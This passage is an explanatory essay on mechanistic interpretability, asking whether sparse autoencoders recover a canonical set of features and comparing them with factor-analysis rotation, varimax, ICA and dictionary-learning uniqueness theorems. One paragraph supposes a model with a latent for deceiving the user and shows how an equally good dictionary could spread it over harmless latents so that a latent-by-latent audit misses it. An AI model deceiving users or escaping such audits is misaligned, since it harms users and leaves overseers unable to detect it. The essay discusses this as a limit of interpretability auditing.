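# Is there a canonical set of features inside a neural network?

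## What a canonical set of features would be

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every position in the input (in a language model, roughly every word). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers stand for. Researchers in the field usually break each activation vector into a sum of simpler parts, hoping that each part corresponds to a feature, a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They disagree about whether there is one right way to break up the vectors.

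In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) decomposed the activity of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, into 49,152 units. One unit stood for Albert Einstein, and in that analysis it was as basic as any other. They then ran a second analysis on the units themselves, which split the Einstein unit into pieces including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Both descriptions make sense to a human reader. The network may have an Einstein feature, or it may have only the pieces, which happen to be active together whenever the text is about him.

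Psychologists have argued over a similar question for about a century. In his 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*, Charles Spearman explained the correlations among people's test scores by a single unobserved quantity, general intelligence or *g*. Edwin Wilson pointed out in a review of the book that more than one constructed variable could serve as *g*. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the dispute from Wilson's review to current machine learning. Psychology and machine learning use related but different mathematics, and an argument that works in one can fail in the other.

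### Neurons, directions and superposition

The obvious candidate for a basic unit is the neuron, a single entry of the activation vector. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In some layers there is a further reason to distrust single entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the entries of such a layer and undo it in the weights that follow. The network then has different entries but behaves exactly as before. This applies to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Single entries have a special meaning only where the network applies a nonlinear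 function to each of them separately.

Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers across all the entries at once. If the features present in an input have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and each has its own direction w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum

h = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from features to activation vector, is linear.

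In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into a layer of two numbers, which has room for only two directions at right angles, and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

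Superposition causes interference between features, which is easy to calculate for the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity (a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1) is 0.31. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. A threshold can filter that out. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, also with strength 1, the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, while the readings for the two active features are only 0.19 each. Superposition is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together, which is why it appeared when features became rare.

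A layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features remains exponential even if each one has to be readable by a simple linear measurement. So the size of a layer gives no useful upper limit on the number of its features.

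It is not certain that large language models use superposition, though the idea is popular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. It notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, and that methods designed to undo superposition can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

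### The sparse autoencoder

The most common of those methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. It has two halves. For an activation vector h with d entries, the encoder computes K activation values, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers by zero. Each column of D is a direction. A latent is one entry of f together with its column, and the dictionary is the whole list of K directions. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average:

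L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activation values to zero. A larger λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, known as L0, low, but this count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize the sum of the activation values instead. However, halving every activation value and doubling every column of D would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers hold each column at length 1. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values on each input.

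For GPT-2 Small, d is 768. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 latents on its eighth layer, and on average only 35 to 44 latents were active at a time.

With 49,152 latents and 768 entries, even a perfect reconstruction gives only 768 equations in 49,152 unknowns, so without a further condition infinitely many sets of activation values would satisfy them. Using the sparsity penalty to narrow the choice assumes that the network's own features are sparse. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) accordingly credits a trained SAE with a sparse description that reconstructs its training data well. The claim that this is the only such description needs separate evidence.

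### The common factor model

Spearman's successors wrote his idea as an equation of much the same shape:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x lists one person's scores on p tests, and ξ ("xi") lists that person's values on m unobserved factors. Λ is the table of loadings, which give the weight of each factor in each test score, and ε lists p remainders, one specific to each test. In the standard version, the remainders are uncorrelated with each other and with the factors, so all the correlation between tests comes from the factors. The model implies the correlation table ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Φ contains the correlations among the factors and Ψ the variances of the remainders.

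Suppose that vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle tests, all scaled to variance 1, share a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so it is 0.72 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.63 for vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.56 for arithmetic and puzzles. The remainders have variances of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51. A psychometrician starts with the three correlations and works back to the loadings.

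Peeters describes the common factor model as a linear autoencoder, and the two are related. Most of the factor model's vocabulary also applies to neural networks if inputs replace persons and the entries of the activation vector replace tests. The table shows the extent of the correspondence.

| | Common factor model | Sparse autoencoder | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed data | Scores of many persons on p tests | Activation vectors of d numbers for many inputs | Yes |
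| Unobserved values | Factor scores of one person | Latent activations on one input | Yes |
| Weights | Loadings | Entries of the latents' directions | Yes |
| Number of units | Fewer factors than tests | Usually more latents than dimensions | No |
| What is left over | A separate noise term for each test | A reconstruction error of no prescribed form | No |
| What a good fit reproduces | Correlations between tests | Each activation vector | No |
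| Values for a single case | Inferred, with uncertainty | Computed exactly by the encoder | No |
| Access to the system | Test scores | The whole network, open to reading and alteration | No |

The number of units matters most for the mathematics. Factor analysis describes test scores with fewer factors than tests, while an SAE describes activations with more latents than dimensions. One of Peeters' conditions for determining the loadings is that there are fewer than half as many factors as tests, and a dictionary of 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions is far from meeting it. Theorems about factors therefore don't automatically apply to latents, even though the equations look alike. An SAE also allows only a few latents to be active at once, a constraint the classical factor model lacks.

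The factor model and the SAE also differ in what they leave unexplained. In the factor model, each remainder belongs to one test by definition, so the model specifies what the factors can leave unexplained. An SAE's reconstruction error is anything the dictionary failed to capture, which may be noise or may contain features spread across hundreds of dimensions.

Interpretability researchers have more direct access to what they study than researchers who study *g*, since nobody can adjust *g* in a person. They can read every number in a network, run the same input again with one direction removed, and compare the outputs. However, Joshi and colleagues limit what can be concluded from such an experiment. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses requests, the researcher has learned that this intervention affects refusals on the prompts tested, but not whether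 that layer holds *the* mechanism of refusal.

### Unique, complete, atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic. Unique means that no variant would serve as well, complete means that no necessary feature is missing, and atomic means that no unit can be divided into smaller ones.

A canonical set of features has to be unique except for trivial changes. Reordering the latents in a dictionary, for example, doesn't count as producing a different set. In factor analysis, reversing the signs of a factor's scores and loadings together is also trivial. An SAE latent can't be flipped this way because its activations are never negative. The interesting failures of uniqueness are the differences that remain after allowing for such changes.

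An example from Leask and colleagues shows that a set of features can have some of these properties without the others. In it, a layer represents coloured shapes with six numbers. The first three mark the colour (red, green, blue) and the last three mark the shape (circle, square, triangle), so a red circle gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on any input. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

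The nine-latent dictionary is complete, since it rebuilds every input exactly. It is also unique if only one latent may be active at a time, because the nine inputs point in nine different directions and no other set of nine directions works. But it is not atomic, because "red circle" divides into "red" and "circle". The loss still favours it over the six-latent dictionary, because the penalty meant to isolate simple features is lower here for compound ones. With directions of length 1, the six-latent dictionary represents a red circle with two activation values of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary uses one value of about 1.41 (the length of the vector), for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

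The six-latent dictionary is complete and, if colours and shapes are the right atoms, atomic, but it is not unique. We can replace the direction for red with (2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1)/3 and the direction for circle with (1, 1, 1, 2, −1, −1)/3, and they still add up to (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Changing the other colours and shapes in the same way gives a second dictionary of six directions, also of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The same latents are active on the same inputs, and the reconstruction is just as exact, but the new direction for red has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the original. The loss is the same for both dictionaries, so a researcher who wanted to remove "red" from the network by subtracting its direction would have to choose between the two directions without help from the loss.

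A dictionary can also fail only at completeness. For example, a layer might have two numbers, where a loud sound sets the first to 3 and a bright light sets the second to 1. The two occur equally often but never together. If the dictionary is allowed only one latent, the direction for loudness reconstructs the layer better than any other. That direction can't be split into parts, but the dictionary has no latent for brightness.

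Atomicity is the hardest of the three properties to establish, because the activation vectors alone cannot show that colours and shapes are the atoms. The six-unit description would fit the network's workings if later layers used colour for one purpose and shape for another, but the larger dictionary might be the better description if they contained a separate routine for each of the nine combinations. This is one reason Barez and colleagues include an effect on behaviour in their definition of a feature. Under that definition, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

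### The weak and strong hypotheses

We have assumed so far that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about networks in general. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a weak version, in which some of the features a network uses are represented as linear directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) restates both versions.

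The weak version has plenty of support. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places, and for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is also hard to refute. Finding a direction for one feature is no evidence that the next feature has one, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. The strong version is easier to refute, and there are already published counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Even so, Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and many of the papers they reviewed used the hypothesis as an assumption to justify a method.

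Both versions depend, sometimes heavily, on what counts as a feature. One network trained on records of the board game Othello looked nonlinear when researchers tried to read off which squares held black or white pieces, because linear measurements were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When they instead tried to read off which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy on the same network rose to 99%.

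"All features" is therefore only as clear as "feature", and Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people can understand would exclude any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. It also nearly assumes that canonical units exist, because it presupposes that large enough networks would all represent the same features.

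Some plans for AI safety depend on such a list. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day enumerate all of a network's features and so show that it does *not* contain certain dangerous computations, such as those for deliberate deception. That conclusion covers everything in the network, including what nobody thought to look for, so a list of directions, such as an SAE's, can support it only if the strong hypothesis is true. Otherwise, a computation that used another kind of representation would not appear in the list. The weak hypothesis is enough for more modest work. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests is useful even if the model also represents refusal in other ways.

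The strong hypothesis would not be enough either. In the coloured-shapes example, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both consist entirely of directions and both rebuild every input. A list of atoms also does not show their combinations, and 49,152 latents form about 1.2 billion pairs. Suppose one complete dictionary for a model has a latent for deceiving the user, and another reconstructs the activations equally well but spreads the same activity over latents for "user", "false statement" and "persuasion", each common in harmless text. An auditor who checks the latents one by one would flag the first dictionary and pass the second, even though the model is the same.

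## Why correlations alone do not fix the factors

The two six-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes had the same loss but different directions for red. Psychologists had a similar problem once they used more than one factor. With one factor and at least three tests, the correlations fix the loadings except for their sign, but with two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings produce exactly the same correlations.

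### Rotating the factors

Suppose that the factors are uncorrelated and that each has variance 1. The factor model's correlation table then simplifies to ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Let R be a rotation, which turns all the axes together without stretching them. Every rotation satisfies RRᵀ = I, where multiplying by I changes nothing. If we replace the loadings Λ by ΛR, we get

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

so the correlations stay the same. Each person's test scores also stay the same if we turn the factors to match:

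x = Λξ + ε = (ΛR)(Rᵀξ) + ε

The new factors Rᵀξ are again uncorrelated with variance 1, so they meet every requirement of the model. Psychometricians call this rotational indeterminacy.

For example, take two verbal tests and two numerical ones, and rotate their loadings by 45 degrees.

| Test | Original loadings | Rotated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8, 0 | 0.57, −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8, 0 | 0.57, −0.57 |
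| Arithmetic | 0, 0.8 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Number series | 0, 0.8 | 0.57, 0.57 |

To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. For vocabulary and reading, the original loadings give 0.64 + 0 and the rotated ones 0.32 + 0.32, which is also 0.64. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the original loadings give 0 and the rotated ones 0.32 − 0.32, which is also 0.

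A psychologist would probably call the original factors verbal ability and numerical ability. After the rotation, one factor raises all four scores and looks like general ability, while the other looks like a leaning towards numbers over words. Someone whose verbal and numerical abilities are both 1 has a general ability of 1.41 and no leaning. Both descriptions predict the same four scores for that person. Testing more people would make the estimated correlations more precise but would not favour either description.

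If the factors may correlate with one another, there is even more freedom, because the axes can also turn separately. Peeters gives the number of extra restrictions needed to fix m factors as at least m² − m, which is 2 for two factors and 90 for ten. (Even then, the factor scores of individual people remain non-unique, for a different reason.)

### Simple structure and varimax

In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing among the rotations by looking for loadings of zero. If most tests draw on only some of a person's abilities, the right rotation should leave each test with few non-zero loadings, a pattern he called simple structure. In the example, the verbal and numerical factors give four zero loadings, while the rotated factors give none.

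Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reproduce the five rules that Thurstone used. Each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and each factor should have a set of tests that do not load on it. For each pair of factors, several tests should load on one and not the other, only a few should load on both, and when there are four or more factors, many should load on neither. If we plot the tests using their loadings on a pair of factors as coordinates, a pattern that follows the rules appears as two streaks running out from the centre. Thurstone thought that his rules were probably enough to make the solution unique, but he had no proof.

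Thurstone rotated the factors by hand and by eye. In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula that a computer can maximize. It takes the variance of the squared loadings across tests for each factor and adds these variances. The variance is large when some loadings are big and the rest are near zero. In the example, the squared loadings on each original factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, so the varimax value is about 0.20. After the 45-degree rotation, every squared loading is 0.32, so the value is 0. For a rotation by any angle θ, the value is 0.20 × cos²(2θ), which is largest at the original axes. It is equally large after a 90-degree rotation, but that only swaps the two factors and reverses the sign of one.

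Simple structure and varimax both add an assumption that we cannot test using the correlations. Suppose people really differed in general ability and in a leaning towards numbers. Their scores would have the same correlations as before, and varimax would still return verbal and numerical ability. Varimax gives the right answer only if each real factor affects some of the tests but not others.

Knowing which loadings are zero helps, but the correlations may still not determine the others. *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, by Sturma, examines the 562 patterns of zeros that rule out rotation, for up to seven tests and three factors. The correlations determine the loadings up to sign in only 174 of these patterns. In the rest, they do not determine how much of each test's variance comes from the factors and how much is specific to the test.

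Psychometricians still treat sparse loadings as a mark of a good solution. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that combines the share of variance the factors explain with the sparseness of the loadings. Rotation does not change the explained variance, so the index ranks two rotations of the same solution by sparseness alone. It can therefore identify the sparser description, but choosing the true one requires assuming, as Thurstone did, that the true factors have sparse loadings.

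### Boxes with known dimensions

Thurstone tested his method on a problem whose answer he knew. He took 20 boxes and calculated 20 quantities from the length x, width y and height z of each, such as x², log x, x² + y² and 2x + 2y. He extracted three factors from the correlations among these quantities, but none of them matched a dimension of the boxes. After he rotated the factors to simple structure, they were easy to recognise as length, width and height.

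*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a later study of boxes that was designed to go badly. Its fictional analyst, Tom Swift, takes 11 measurements of each of 63 metal boxes. Five are basic: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six, such as volume, weight and surface area, follow from these. Swift uses principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis that looks for the combinations of measurements with the largest variance. He keeps three components and rotates them so that they stay uncorrelated.

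The three components account for 90.7% of the variance, and Swift names them compactness, intensity and shortness. Compactness includes both thickness and width, and intensity includes both density and cost per pound. When he adds nine more measurements, including hardness and boiling point, he gets five components, among them "impressiveness" and "cohesiveness". Armstrong concludes that without a prior theory Swift has no way to tell whether his results are any good.

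Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift's choices instead. They listed six mistakes and repeated the analysis on a correlation table that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had generated by a method like Armstrong's. Two of the mistakes seem to explain most of the failure.

Swift kept too few components. Armstrong reported that with four, Swift would have found thickness, width, length and intensity. Swift also forced the components to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong had made every box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide, so the dimensions tended to increase together. Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 boxes under these rules and found a correlation of 0.60 between thickness and width. In Tucker's data, with four uncorrelated components, the width measurement loaded 0.89 on the width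 component, but also 0.38 on thickness and 0.24 on length. With four factors that could correlate, it loaded 1.02 on width, 0.03 on thickness and −0.12 on length. (Loadings above 1 are possible when factors correlate.) Thurstone had allowed for correlated dimensions in his own box problem, reasoning that a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

Density and cost per pound still shared a factor in the repaired analysis. Both depend only on the metal, and Armstrong used nine metals, so the 63 boxes had only nine different pairs of values. Cost per pound also affected none of the other measurements, and a quantity that affects only one measurement cannot appear as a common factor.

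Armstrong's warning still holds after the repair, because Swift could not tell from the 90.7% of variance explained that anything was wrong. Two statistical rules indicated four factors, but Preacher and MacCallum made the final choice by picking the solution that was easiest to interpret, and they knew what the boxes were. Successful tests with known answers were also rare. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* lists three, on boxes, balls and cups of coffee, and describes each as a single demonstration.

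### How non-Gaussian factors break the symmetry

*Independent component analysis as a rotation method* (Jennrich and Trendafilov, 2005) also solved Thurstone's box problem, by finding the rotation that makes the components as independent of each other as possible, without requiring simple loadings. This recovered the dimensions of each box accurately, and the loadings were also simple.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose we toss two coins and write 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The four results, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), form the corners of a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same results become (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The two new quantities still have zero correlation, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. We can therefore tell the two sets of axes apart by testing for independence,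 but not by measuring correlation.

This test fails when the factors are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow a bell curve. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so the rotated factors are just as independent as the original ones. No other distribution of independent variables has this property, by a theorem that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. This symmetry is why all rotations of a Gaussian factor model fit the data equally well, as the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed in 1956. A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its averages, variances and correlations, so no analysis of the data can find the axes.

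Independent component analysis (ICA) is the general method of finding axes through independence. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that it determines the factors, except for their order, sign and scale, if they are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. His theorem assumes that there is no noise and that there are no more factors than observed variables. (An SAE with more latents than dimensions violates the last condition.)

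In a 2022 version of their paper, Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax had already been doing much the same thing. They apply it to the tables of both factor scores and loadings. For uncorrelated scores with mean 0 and variance 1, varimax amounts to maximizing the sum of the factors' average fourth powers. The average fourth power of such a score is its kurtosis, κ, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one that is usually near zero but occasionally large.

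We can check when this works with two independent factors a and b, both symmetric around zero and with the same kurtosis κ. On the original axes, the average fourth powers sum to 2κ. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new factors are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each has an average fourth power of (κ + 6 + κ)/4, so the sum is κ + 3. The original axes therefore have the higher sum only if 2κ > κ + 3, which means κ > 3.

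| Two independent factors | κ | Original axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Zero in 90% of cases, otherwise plus or minus a fixed amount | 10 | 20 | 13 |

Varimax picks the right axes for the sparse factors but the wrong ones for the coins, even though ICA could find the right ones there. For the Gaussian factors, the data provide no basis for choosing axes.

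Rohe and Zeng prove the general result under three main conditions. The cases (people, in a psychological study) must be independent draws from one distribution, the factors must be independent of one another, and each factor must have a kurtosis above 3. With enough data and some limits on extreme values, varimax then recovers the factors, except for their order and sign. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. This gives Thurstone's search for zeros a justification he lacked. The streaks in his plots are evidence that the points are not Gaussian, and therefore that there are axes to find.

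They illustrate the method with citations among 22,688 academic journals. The plots show clear streaks, and after rotation the axes correspond to academic fields.

Independence between factors is the hardest of the three conditions to accept. Rohe and Zeng point out that it is sufficient but not necessary, and that in practice varimax often comes close to recovering correlated factors. But in the coloured-shapes example, every input has exactly one colour and exactly one shape, and this dependence let a second set of directions reconstruct the inputs just as well. Features of text are unlikely to be independent either, since a passage about Einstein is likely to involve both science and Germany. The kurtosis condition can also hold too weakly to be useful. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) shows that whether varimax succeeds depends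 on how far the kurtosis exceeds 3, as well as on the number of cases and factors.

### Which axes matter in a network

A transformer's residual stream also has a rotational symmetry, because the weights around it can compensate for a rotation. If we rotate the activation vector h to Rh, we must replace each weight matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ to get the same result, since WRᵀRh = Wh. We must also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, so that its output is already rotated. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, notes that the same R must apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the final output, because they all share one stream.

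The symmetry also depends on how the network normalizes the stream before each layer reads it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change that number, but stretching the axes generally would. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which we must merge into the weights that follow before we rotate. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which begins by subtracting the average of the entries. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so most rotations would change the result. But subtracting an average is linear, so we can build it into the weights that write to the stream and then rotate freely.

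Rotating the residual stream does not make its features any less unique, even though the algebra is the same as in factor analysis. A psychologist who rotates the factors keeps the test scores and changes what the factors are. Rotating the residual stream changes its entries, which correspond to the test scores, and turns every feature's direction along with them. If d was the direction for French text, it becomes Rd, and its cosine similarity with every other feature's direction stays the same. If we rotate an SAE's weights in the same way, the same latents are active on the same inputs, and the loss is unchanged.

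Mixing an SAE's latents with one another is the closer counterpart of rotating factors, and the sparsity penalty does differ between such mixtures. If one latent has an activation of 1 and another has 0, rotating the pair by 45 degrees can change both values to 0.71, which raises their sum from 1 to 1.41. The penalty has a role like that of simple structure, except that Thurstone wanted each test to depend on few factors, while an SAE is trained so that each input activates few latents. Rohe and Zeng's result for factor scores is therefore the more relevant one for SAEs, as far as its conditions hold.

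The training process can favour certain axes even where the finished network does not need them. Researchers usually train transformers with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its path depends on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrates this in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head uses two tables of weights, for queries and keys, to decide which positions to draw on, and only the product of the tables affects the outcome. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of these tables. The copies stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

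Other experiments suggest the same for transformers. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights trained markedly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its weights. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotation hardly affected ResNet-50, an image classifier. These results make it plausible that individual entries of a trained residual stream are less arbitrary than the symmetry suggests, but none of the experiments tested whether the entries are interpretable.

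The axes also affect the network's behaviour inside a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, with length 1.41. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before the function gives a different result from rotating after it, and no change in the surrounding weights can simply undo the rotation. Singh proves that a function applied entry by entry can commute with every rotation only if it is linear. He states the result for training algorithms, but it also applies to the nonlinear functions inside a network.

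This makes neurons better candidates for natural units than entries of the residual stream. Yet an early experiment seemed to show that neurons were no more meaningful than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers, then did the same for random directions in the same layers. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron, and the researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

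They judged by looking at the top few images, and people are good at finding a common theme in a small set. *Network Dissection*, a 2017 paper by David Bau and colleagues, instead compared units with a large collection of labelled visual concepts and counted the concepts that matched a unit. Randomly rotating a layer sharply reduced that count, so neurons in those networks were more interpretable than random directions. But a neuron is not always a single feature, as the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts shows.

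## When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

Thurstone hoped that zeros in the right places would make a set of factors unique, but he had no proof. Proofs exist for dictionaries, including those with many more directions than the layer has dimensions. These proofs are the strongest argument that a network could have a canonical set of features, so their assumptions matter.

### Reading the directions off the data

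Suppose three lines cross at the centre of a page, 60 degrees apart, and each line is the direction of one feature. If every data point uses a single feature, with a strength that varies and can be negative, all the points lie on the three lines. Anyone who plots the data can see the directions, even though there are three features and only two dimensions.

If every point uses two features, the data cover the whole page, because any two of the lines are enough to reach any point. Three different lines would reconstruct the data just as exactly, so the directions are lost. (The points might be denser in some places than in others, which a method like ICA could use, but reconstruction error ignores density.)

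In three dimensions, the directions can again be recovered from the data. If there are four directions, no three of them in one plane, and every data point combines two of them, the data lie on six planes, one for each pair. Each direction belongs to three pairs, so three of the planes meet along it. No other line lies on more than two of the planes, so no other set of four directions gives the same six planes.

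Some points remain ambiguous. The plane of directions 1 and 2 crosses the plane of directions 3 and 4 along a line, and a point on that line could come from either pair. The spark condition rules this out. It requires that two different lists of activations, each with at most k non-zero values, never produce the same vector. This holds when any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. (The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are *not* independent.)

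The example fails the condition because four independent directions need four dimensions. But in a layer with at least 2k dimensions, almost every dictionary satisfies it, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) explain in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would allow up to 384 active features, regardless of the dictionary's size. Checking the condition for a particular dictionary is much harder, and no efficient general method is known.

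Independence is also too weak when the data contain errors. The restricted isometry property is a graded version of the spark condition. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every list of activations z with few non-zero values, where δ is less than 1. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are independent, but moving an activation of 1 from one to the other changes the vector by only 0.14. A reconstruction error of that size would hide which of the two was active. The property excludes such pairs if δ is small.

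### The uniqueness theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general theorem based on this geometry. Suppose a dictionary A of m directions satisfies the spark condition and generates all the data, with at most k directions active at a time. Suppose also the data contain enough varied examples of every combination of k directions. Then any dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active at a time, matches A except for the order and scale of the directions.

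How many examples are enough depends on how they arise. If the strengths are random, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough with probability one. The proof works like the example with the planes. Examples of the same combination span a k-dimensional subspace, and k of the rival dictionary's directions must span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates the individual directions.

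Unlike Comon's theorem about ICA, this theorem allows more features than dimensions. It also explains why the coloured shapes had two equally good six-latent dictionaries. Their directions were independent, so the spark condition held, but every colour and shape that was present had a strength of 1, so all red circles were a single point instead of a plane. If one input had red at strength 2 and circle at strength 1, its vector would be (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The second dictionary's directions for red and circle cannot produce this vector, because their other entries cancel only when the two strengths are equal. If the strengths varied separately, the original dictionary would be the only one.

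There is some evidence that the theorem describes what happens with real data. In an experiment that Hillar and Sommer discuss, researchers used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural photographs to half their size, then trained a dictionary on the compressed patches. The dictionary looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated its activations with the original patches, they recovered the stripe-like patterns found in a dictionary trained on uncompressed photographs. The activations still carried the same information even though the compression had scrambled the directions.

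The requirement that every combination occur is harder to accept, because 49,152 features with 40 active at a time give about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer are enough if, for each feature, the combinations containing it have no other feature in common. For example, suppose nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the combinations are the three rows and three columns. Each feature is the only one that its row and column share, so these six of the 84 possible combinations are enough. Each combination still has to occur many times with varied strengths.

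Their theorem also guarantees that if the error in the data is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. The theorem still applies when an analyst allows for too many directions. If the analyst of the nine-feature grid allows ten, the theorem guarantees the recovery of at least eight of the nine.

Uniqueness can also come from sparse loadings, as Thurstone wanted. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) assume that each factor has at least two anchors, which are observed variables that depend on that factor alone and respond to it in the same way. Under some further conditions, the data then determine each factor up to a reversible transformation of its own values. This transformation may stretch the factor's range unevenly, but it cannot mix the factor with another one. The result holds even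 for correlated Gaussian factors, which ICA and varimax cannot reliably separate. But each factor needs at least two anchors of its own, so a layer of 768 entries could have at most 384 such features, and the result therefore cannot help with superposition.

### The atomic theory

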